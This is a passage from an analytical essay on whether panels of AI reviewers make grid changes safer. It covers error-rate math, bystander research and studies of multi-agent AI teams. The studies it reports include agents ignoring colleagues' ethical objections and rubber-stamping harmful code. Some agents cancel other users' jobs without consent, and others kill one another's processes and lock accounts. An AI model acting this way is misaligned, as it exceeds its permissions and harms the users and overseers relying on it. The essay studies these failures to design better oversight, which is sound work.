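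MCAS was added to improve the aircraft's handling, so the case also supports Perrow's concern about added parts. An AI reviewer that can block grid changes on its own, based on one possibly faulty simulation, would be a similar addition. Checking the simulation against a few direct measurements could be more useful than adding a second reviewer.

### The break-even condition

Whether a panel is worth having depends on how much error it removes and how much its own machinery adds. Let $p$ be the error rate of a single reviewer and $m$ that of a majority of three. Let $c$ be the probability that the arrangement itself fails and produces a wrong decision, whatever the reviewers concluded. The panel's total error rate is $c + (1-c)m$, and it beats a single reviewer if

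$$c + (1-c)m < p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

For the grid reviewers, $p$ is 10%. If their errors are independent, $m$ is 2.8%, so $c$ must be below 0.072/0.972, or 7.4%. (The limit for von Neumann's voter was slightly higher, at 7.6%, because a voter that reverses the outcome sometimes corrects a wrong majority.) With a correlation of 0.4 in the mixture model, $m$ is 5.7% and the limit falls to 4.6%. Even a fairly unreliable arrangement could meet either limit.

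Better reviewers leave much less room:

| Error rate of a single reviewer | Highest permissible $c$, independent errors | Highest permissible $c$, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.58% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

When each reviewer's error rate $p$ is small, independent reviewers almost never form a wrong majority, and correlated ones do so at a rate of about $\rho p$. A panel therefore beats a single reviewer only if the machinery around it fails at a rate below about $(1-\rho)p$. If developers make each reviewer ten times more reliable, the machinery must also become about ten times more reliable. Suppose the machinery fails 1% of the time. A panel is still worth having if each reviewer errs 10% of the time, but if each errs 0.1% of the time, the panel errs about 1% of the time, ten times as often as a single reviewer.

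An operator can ease this limit by having any missing verdict or crashed program block the change, as the Shuttle's backup in effect blocked the launch. Such failures then add to wrongful rejections but never to wrongful approvals. This default suits routine changes to settings but not emergency cuts in load.

The operator also has to estimate $c$ by testing the whole arrangement, not just the reviewers. Showing with 95% confidence that $c$ is below 4.6% takes about 65 representative trials with no machinery failures, and showing that it is below 0.06% takes about 5,000. Those trials could still miss overcompensation, because engineers may become careless only after months of relying on the panel.

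## Diffusion of responsibility in human groups and AI teams

Sagan expected some guards to shirk because each would count on the others. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Reviewers affected by diffusion don't look for the danger, or see it and leave it to somebody else, whereas reviewers who share an error look for the danger and miss it. Diffusion is a problem for the panel calculations because they assume that a reviewer's error rate when working alone stays the same when others join.

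### A seizure heard over an intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are less likely to help when they believe that others could. They had in mind the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which, according to press reports, 38 people witnessed without helping. (Later research has questioned that account.)

In the experiment, each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone was on at a time, and all the other voices were recordings. One recording was of a man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he became incoherent, asked for help, choked and went silent. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

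| Other listeners the student believed in | Students who went for help before the fit ended | Chance that at least one person in such a group would help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

The last column uses the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, $1-(1-P)^n$, which Darley and Latané also applied to their bystanders. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping by the end of the fit, the victim has an 84% chance of getting help ($1-0.69^5$), about the same as with a single bystander. If all five had been as ready to act as a lone bystander, the chance would have been 99.99%. Early in the fit, the four extra people lowered the victim's chance of getting help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, but none of those who believed that four others were listening had.

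Only 13 students were in the five-bystander condition, and four of them helped in time. With so few students, the true individual rate of helping could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61%, which puts the chance that at least one of five bystanders would help between 38% and 99%. The drop in each person's readiness to act is better established than the claim that it exactly cancelled the benefit of having more bystanders.

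The students who didn't help were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. With others listening, the responsibility and any later blame were shared, and somebody else might already have gone for help. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had made no difference to them, so asking people whether they are shirking is probably a poor way to find out.

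The same formula shows how much shirking a panel can tolerate. If one person working alone acts with probability $p_1$, then $n$ people do no better than one when each acts with probability

$$p_n = 1-(1-p_1)^{1/n}$$

For $p_1$ = 85%, five people acting independently match one person alone if each responds 32% of the time, which is close to the rate Darley and Latané observed. Suppose a grid reviewer working alone catches 90% of dangerous changes. If any one of three reviewers can block a change and their errors are independent, the panel beats the single reviewer as long as each member still catches more than 54%. Under a majority vote, each must catch more than 80%. With an error correlation of 0.4 in the mixture model, that threshold rises to 85%, so a drop of five percentage points in each reviewer's catch rate would cancel the benefit of the vote.

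### Bystanders on camera

In real emergencies, people are often more likely to get help than the experiment suggests. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

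This doesn't contradict Darley and Latané, because the videos can't show what the same people would have done alone. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and roughly 23% of them intervened. A large enough crowd can make help likely even if each member is reluctant. Philpot and colleagues also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as intervention, and their cameras covered city centres with many bars. Earlier studies based on police files found that somebody intervened in 11% and 74% of incidents, so the result depends heavily on how researchers collect the cases.

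People on a street can usually see whether anyone has stepped in, but the students on the intercom could not. Darley and Latané suggested that communication might have counteracted the effect. Visibility may not be the whole explanation, though. Philpot and colleagues cite Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, in which larger groups gave more help even when the bystanders were separated. The five students whose combined chance of helping was no better than one person's therefore look like an unfavourable case rather than the general rule.

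Like the students, AI reviewers that work separately do not know what the others have done. An operator can require a verdict from each one, but a reviewer can still return "approve" after a careless check.

### AI consultancies and software teams

Language models may not behave like the students, since they don't fear embarrassment in front of strangers. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy answered a client's request for a profitable strategy. The team's agents, with roles such as research director or web-search intern, exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. In the other two, a team of coding agents built a program.

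In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The consultancy requests were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. AI graders scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models as the ethical standard. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents.

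One client was a bank that profited most from borrowers who extended their loans and paid late fees, and these borrowers were often poor or from minority communities. A single agent refused to target them and proposed products to improve customers' finances. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team recommended marketing to areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

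Single agents refused more requests outright, and refusals get very high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap between single agents and teams. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, leaving only proposals that did what the client asked, the lead was still 2.27 points, about 78% of the original. The gap also appeared when the researchers compared proposals for the same client. For a request about selling painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

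People recruited online, who didn't know which system had written each proposal, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters.

The transcripts suggest several reasons for the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as preparing financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. A project ends if the only agent working on it refuses, but a team may continue without a member that refuses. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced method for ranking news articles approved a colleague's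 strategy that maximised misinformation, without mentioning the conflict.

In another run, the bad result looks more like a misunderstanding than diffused responsibility, because one agent wrote the documentation and another wrote the code. The documentation said the code would minimise misinformation, but the code moved the articles most likely to contain it to the top of the list. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

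The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and medical software tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. This is not good evidence that those teams were safe, because GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores as a single agent and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

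Wrong answers from peers can sway other model families. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated colleagues supported a wrong answer. Two such colleagues cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted them. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to conformity than to neglect of a duty.

### One manager and eight coders

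A later study by some of the same researchers, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), examined the cause of the gap and ways to close it. It used a fixed team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager read the task, divided it into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.

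In the first task, the team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allowed treatment for at most 14, so even a program that treated only patients with sepsis would have missed half of them. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Srinivasan and colleagues used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score and ran each combination of model and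 arrangement about 30 times.

In the second task, a news recommender had to choose 50 of 90 articles, 45 of which contained misinformation. The goals were at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views. Neither goal was achievable with a full list, even by itself. Only 45 articles were sound, so at least 10% of the list had to be misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles together had about 4.3 million views.

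The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than a single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

A gap of 59 points on the sepsis task means that the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on this task and the smallest on the recommender. Better models therefore don't reliably make safer teams, and a good result on one task says little about the next. An operator who saw the gap on a sepsis task nearly vanish with Opus 4.5 might have thought the problem solved, yet the next two Opus models in this study had large gaps. (The comparison is loose, because the teams in the earlier study had to approve one another's code.)

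In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients. Opus 4.1 showed a clear ethics gap, Opus 4.7 showed some gap, and the other models showed smaller ones. Some of these comparisons are weak because many runs produced no proposal to grade, 124 of 150 in the worst case.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

On the sepsis task, responsibility could lapse in two ways. A coder working on one part might never run the finished program on real patient records, and so not notice that it missed most sepsis cases. Or a coder might notice the problem but do nothing because another agent had written the faulty part.

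Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents passed the problem to another agent or argued that it needed no fixing. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

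To estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain, they used a mediation analysis. This asks whether the difference between two groups shrinks when the comparison takes account of some intermediate step. For example, if patients at one hospital recover faster but the advantage vanishes among patients who received the same drug, the drug may be the reason. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The estimated gap then changed as follows:

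| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84%, and the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. The final model estimates each run's safety score as

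$$\text{score} = \text{model} + \text{arrangement} + 0.096\,T - 0.176\,D + 0.358\,F$$

where $T$, $D$ and $F$ are 1 if any agent tested the program, discovered harm or tried to fix it, and 0 otherwise. A run with all three gains about 28 points. One in which an agent tested the program, found harm and did nothing loses 8 points. Finding harm doesn't cause harm, of course. Agents can discover it only where it exists, so a discovery with no attempted fix identifies a bad program that stayed bad.

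The analysis does not prove that diffused responsibility caused 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements did cause the overall differences in safety, but the three behaviours were only observed, not assigned. A single agent that sees the whole task may both test more and write a more cautious program, and the analysis would then attribute to testing some of the safety that came from caution. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final score, which could have biased its judgements. It had to support every positive judgement with a quotation, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

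Results from the recommender task support the explanation much less. Single agents led by 12.4 points on average, and accounting for the same three behaviours reduced the gap to 10.4, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant. At least one agent discovered the harm in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, and in none of the team runs with Mythos Preview. On the sepsis task, the figure for ordinary team runs was 27%.

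Something else must explain most of the recommender gap, and a design difference reported in the earlier study is a plausible candidate. With Opus 4.1, single agents mostly combined a language model's judgement with fixed rules, such as filtering out articles with sensational headlines, while teams mostly relied on the language model alone. If dividing the work led teams to leave out a safeguard at the design stage, the harm could have occurred without any agent noticing it and ignoring it.

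### Naming one agent

To close the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues tried requiring each coder to get approval from a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager before finishing. None of these reviews worked reliably, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for dangers in the whole system. A group chat for all nine agents helped only some models.

Two remedies worked better. In one, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. In the other, the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and free to change any file. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's score, averaged over the five models.

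| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead alone did about as well as replacing the team with a single agent on the sepsis task, but achieved almost nothing on the recommender. The document and lead together were the most reliable remedy, though they recovered only about two thirds of the gap on the recommender. These results are averages across models, and the differences between models were large. On the sepsis task, the lead added 79 points with Mythos Preview and nothing with Opus 4.1, whose teams had little to recover.

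The lead and the document seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, testing, discovering and fixing account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document probably made each agent choose more cautiously within its own part, apparently without making agents check more. That would explain why the two remedies work well together.

In one failed remedy, Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whoever had written the faulty part. This nominally gave eight agents the same duty and freedom as the safety lead, but it didn't reliably close the gap. Knowing about the danger and being allowed to fix it were evidently not enough when seven others had the same instructions. Diffusion of responsibility predicts this result, which is arguably better evidence for that explanation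 than the mediation analysis because the researchers assigned the instructions themselves.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study decisions in which agents act in turn and see all earlier moves. They call an agent responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it whatever the others did, and responsibility diffused if two or more agents are responsible. They prove that a procedure can rule out diffusion only if, whatever sequence of moves the agents make, one agent eventually gets the power to choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

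Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao's idea differs from theirs because it concerns who could have prevented an outcome, not whether agents neglect to act. Applied to the grid, though, it shows that avoiding diffusion conflicts with redundancy. Suppose two reviewers examine each change in turn and either can block it. If a dangerous change gets through, each could have stopped it, so responsibility is diffused by Naumov and Tao's definition. But the reviewers are backups for each other precisely because either can block a change. An operator who wants redundancy must therefore accept diffusion in this formal sense and try to prevent the neglect that may come with it.

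One grid reviewer could act as safety lead, with the explicit duty to run the full simulation and confirm that the change is safe as a whole, while the others keep their own checks and vetoes. If the others lost their vetoes, the lead would become a single point of failure. On a live grid, it could also be safer to let the lead stop a change but not rewrite it, instead of letting it change any file.

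### The single agent as a standard

Both studies treat the single agent's behaviour as the standard that a team should match. That is reasonable when the single agent refuses to help a bank exploit poor customers, but less clearly so on the sepsis task, where a program can get a perfect safety score by treating everyone, just as a grid reviewer can avoid approving dangerous changes by rejecting every change. With Opus 4.5, Shen and colleagues found that most single agents used simple prompts whose default was to treat all patients. Teams were more selective, which saved money but missed some cases. Caution is easy to defend because a missed case was fatal in this scenario, but a score based only on missed cases does not measure the benefit of avoiding needless treatment.

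The tasks also force a choice between safety and profit, so a team that pursues its assigned goals more effectively may look less safe for that reason alone. The gap could be much smaller where the safe answer is also the profitable one, and neither study shows how often ordinary work resembles these tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents can also cause harm by taking initiative beyond their instructions, so staying within their assigned parts is not simply a fault. Their study covers only Claude models, so nobody yet knows whether a safety lead would help teams built on other models.

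For redundancy, the most important limit is that these teams divided a task. When three grid reviewers each receive the whole proposal, none can treat a problem as belonging to another reviewer's part. An operator can also avoid telling them that the others exist. Darley and Latané's students reacted to listeners who were only recordings, so believing that others were present was enough to produce the effect. A person usually notices colleagues, but an AI instance can detect them only if its context mentions them or contains evidence of them. Neither AI study tested whether leaving out any mention of the other reviewers would keep each one as careful as it is alone. An operator could test this cheaply by giving the same reviewer the same proposals with and without a sentence about its colleagues, and counting both the dangerous changes it approves and the safe ones it blocks.

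## What communication and divided work do to errors

Keeping reviewers unaware of one another protects their independence, but it also stops them from correcting one another. If one grid reviewer discovers that a change would upset a neighbouring relay, it can't warn the other two, and they may outvote it. Reviewers that communicate can share such a discovery, but they can also spread a mistake, so three approvals from reviewers that have read each other's verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

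### Copying earlier verdicts

Suppose 25 people have to choose between two options, and each has a private clue that points to the right one 70% of the time. They choose in turn. Each person sees what the earlier people chose, but not their clues, and makes the best guess from those choices and their own clue. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own clue.

1. The first person follows their own clue, so the choice reveals it.
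2. The second person does too. Even if the two clues conflict, the evidence is balanced, so this choice also reveals a clue.
3. If the first two chose the same option, the third person knows of two clues in its favour and chooses it whatever their own clue suggests.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice with either clue. The fourth is therefore in the same position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after.

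Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the next two start afresh, so the first pair to agree decides for the whole group. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, which gives

$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

A majority of 25 people who chose separately would be wrong only about 1.7% of the time. The queue does better than a single person, who is wrong 30% of the time, but only about as well as a majority of five people choosing separately. Making the queue longer doesn't help, because a cascade has usually started by the fourth person, and once it starts, later choices add no information.

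With only three reviewers and a majority vote, deciding in turn does not make the panel less accurate in this model. If the first two agree, they have already settled the vote, and if they disagree, the third decides it. Accuracy suffers more when any one reviewer can block a change. Under that rule, three independent grid reviewers let through 0.1% of dangerous changes, but the panel lets through 1% if the third always defers to two approvals.

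Cascades start because people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If everyone in the queue could see all the earlier clues, the last person could count all 25 and would err as rarely as the majority. AI agents can easily share their full reasoning, so discussion among them could in principle avoid cascades.

In practice, groups of agents often fail to use what their members collectively know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts that should have led them to the right one were known only to individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other Claude models in only 17% to 36%. Voting without discussion would not help,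 because the shared facts favour the wrong option. Agents have to share the facts that only they hold, and the others have to take those facts into account.

### Debate against a plain vote

In a typical AI debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a small model on seven question sets covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic. The table shows average accuracy.

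| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote alone did best on average with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, where Qwen's vote was right on 99% of the problems before any debate and on 76% after two rounds. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some other subjects, including medicine. With a larger Qwen model, the best debate scored 94.0% on school mathematics and the plain vote scored 94.3%.

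Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each agent's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. Five agents give three right answers on average, so the expected share of right balls afterwards is

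$$E[p_1] = \frac{6 + 5 \times 0.6}{10 + 5} = 0.6 = p_0$$

Debate can move a group towards the truth or away from it, but on average each agent is as accurate afterwards as before. This makes an agent's accuracy a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

The vote can still get worse, because all five agents have added the same balls and now tend to err together. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round. Its accuracy drops more when the agents are easier to sway. If they start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of six and four balls, it falls to 64.6% after one round.

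The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That seems too pessimistic where agents can check an argument, as in much of mathematics. Choi and colleagues also tried an idealised debate in which any agent that reached the right answer never abandoned it, and Qwen's average rose as high as 84%. Running such a debate requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, reached about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

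Reading another model's reasoning can help a lot when that model knows more. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two older models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answer multiple-choice questions separately and then revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. In cybersecurity, Phi-3 improved from 60.3% to 93.1%, correcting 20 answers and changing one from right to wrong. Gemma-2 also improved, from 87.9% to 93.1%, so the exchange did more than let the weaker model copy the stronger one. But in computer networking, Phi-3 gained eight percentage points while Gemma-2 lost one. A third model that judged the revised answers also changed slightly more of Gemma-2's original answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

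These tests were small. The cybersecurity percentages are based on only 58 questions, and two models can't provide a majority vote for comparison. The results still show that a net change in accuracy can hide both corrected answers and new errors, which an operator should count separately.

A grid operator can get some of the benefits of both independent review and discussion by recording each reviewer's verdict before any discussion. This keeps the first votes independent and shows who later changed their mind. The operator could also let reviewers change an approval to a rejection after discussion, but not the reverse. A reviewer who found a problem could then persuade the others to reject the change, and the most harm a persuasive but mistaken reviewer could do is block a safe one.

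### Tasks that suit a team

Most agent teams divide a task, so their benefit depends on whether the parts can be done separately. The agent-scaling study by Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In a centralised team, one agent directs the others and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team combines the two. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without a vote. The table shows the change in average success relative to a single agent.

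| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

In financial analysis, different agents could search news and company filings at the same time, and the centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft takes a short chain of steps. A single agent made one item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to the crafting. Centralised teams succeeded 28.2%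 of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget of steps, so each team member had fewer. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that some of the losses come from each agent having fewer steps. Developers often let teams use more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams usually use three to ten times as many as a single agent. The extra tokens may partly explain why a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal Anthropic research test.

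Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration. The threshold also provides little evidence about a panel of grid reviewers who each examine the whole proposal and vote, because none of the four team designs simply had independent agents vote.

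The study's most striking figures concern errors. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and a central coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records and estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. They can't mean that teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong, since a single agent already failed on 43% of the Minecraft tasks. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues define a different ratio:

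$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks completed. This ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3 overall, but on individual tasks it ranged from 0.57 for the centralised team in financial analysis to 1.9 for independent agents in Minecraft. Teams did better on both measures when somebody checked the work before passing it on, but the task-level ratio is the better guide to how often a team will fail.

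Searching is another kind of work that divides well. Anthropic had one group of agents search open-source software for security flaws independently, each in an assigned part, while another group of 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. The independent agents, running Mythos Preview, found 21 flaws, and the communicating ones found 266 with about four times as many tokens. About half of the 266 were outside the parts assigned to the independent agents. Within the same core code, the two methods seemed about equally cost-effective. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger group missed.

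Writing software together is harder because the parts have to fit. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their proposed changes unmerged in the larger groups, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes merged, but its games, like all the others, were bad.

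### Identical agents and the same choice

Dividing work requires agents to do different things, which is difficult for copies of one model with similar contexts. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". Duplicate names do little harm, but the tendency to make the same choice can waste shared resources. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents competing for a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

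*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes tests in which 16 agents shared two simulated servers. Each agent had one job to complete before a deadline. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B could handle two. In a preliminary test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten it rejected switched to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. Agents that couldn't see the counts finished sooner because they had less reason to move together.

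In the main experiments, server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Agents that didn't know A could recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions from a controlled starting point, so sixteen agents explored no more than one would have.

Ezaki and colleagues then showed a record of a successful request to A to the nine agents that were still waiting. When the agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 and also knew that A would stay available, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials. A completed six jobs and B was idle, although the two servers could have completed eight. Any one agent would have done better at B, where it was certain to succeed, but if all nine had chosen B for that reason, they would have completed only two jobs.

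Random choice solves only part of this. If $m$ agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$C = \min(m, 6) + \min(9-m, 2)$$

If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, the best probability is about three quarters, which gives 7.4 jobs on average. The agents can reach eight every time only if they differ in some way.

Even a meaningless difference between agents can be enough to make them spread out their choices. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others the numbers differed, with each number equally common overall. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the groups with different numbers spread their requests across the servers better and completed more jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server hardly changed, so the benefit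 came from agents in the same group making different choices.

On a power grid, ten agents that each notice spare capacity on the same line could all reroute electricity through it and overload it. Better information about spare capacity would not prevent the overload and might make it more likely. A program that lets each agent reserve part of the capacity before using it would prevent it, because after each reservation the others would see less capacity left.

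### One agent for each user

Agents have a further difficulty when they work for different people who want different results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, each with a shared resource too scarce to satisfy everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The figures for the computing budget and the software release are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

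| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per user, able to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. When the teams sharing a computing budget could not communicate, their results fell to 7% of the best achievable value.

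On the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The larger teams therefore had fewer active agents (1.6, compared with 2.6), which resembles diffusion of responsibility. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores, so a measure of total output would have rewarded it.

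At the clinic, messaging between agents sometimes made results worse. Opus 5 teams whose agents shared patient notes but could not message one another succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with both notes and messaging. Missing information was not the main problem for this model either, because when patients' facts arrived over several calls, the agent that acted last already had all the relevant facts in 57% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient. The agent often booked a later day because an earlier one would have meant moving another patient.

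Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size share the computing budget. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator. At the clinic, firm instructions to book a same-day visit and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't have those instructions, so this result doesn't show that a team is inherently better at the task.

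Conflicts can be much worse when the users' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents assumed they were being sabotaged and retaliated by killing one another's processes and locking one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of these came only after one agent had shut the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

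During a power shortage, large customers on the grid might each have an agent arguing for their own supply. A single coordinator would probably ration power better, but its mistakes would affect every customer, so its decisions would need an independent check.

### A thousand agents on one proof

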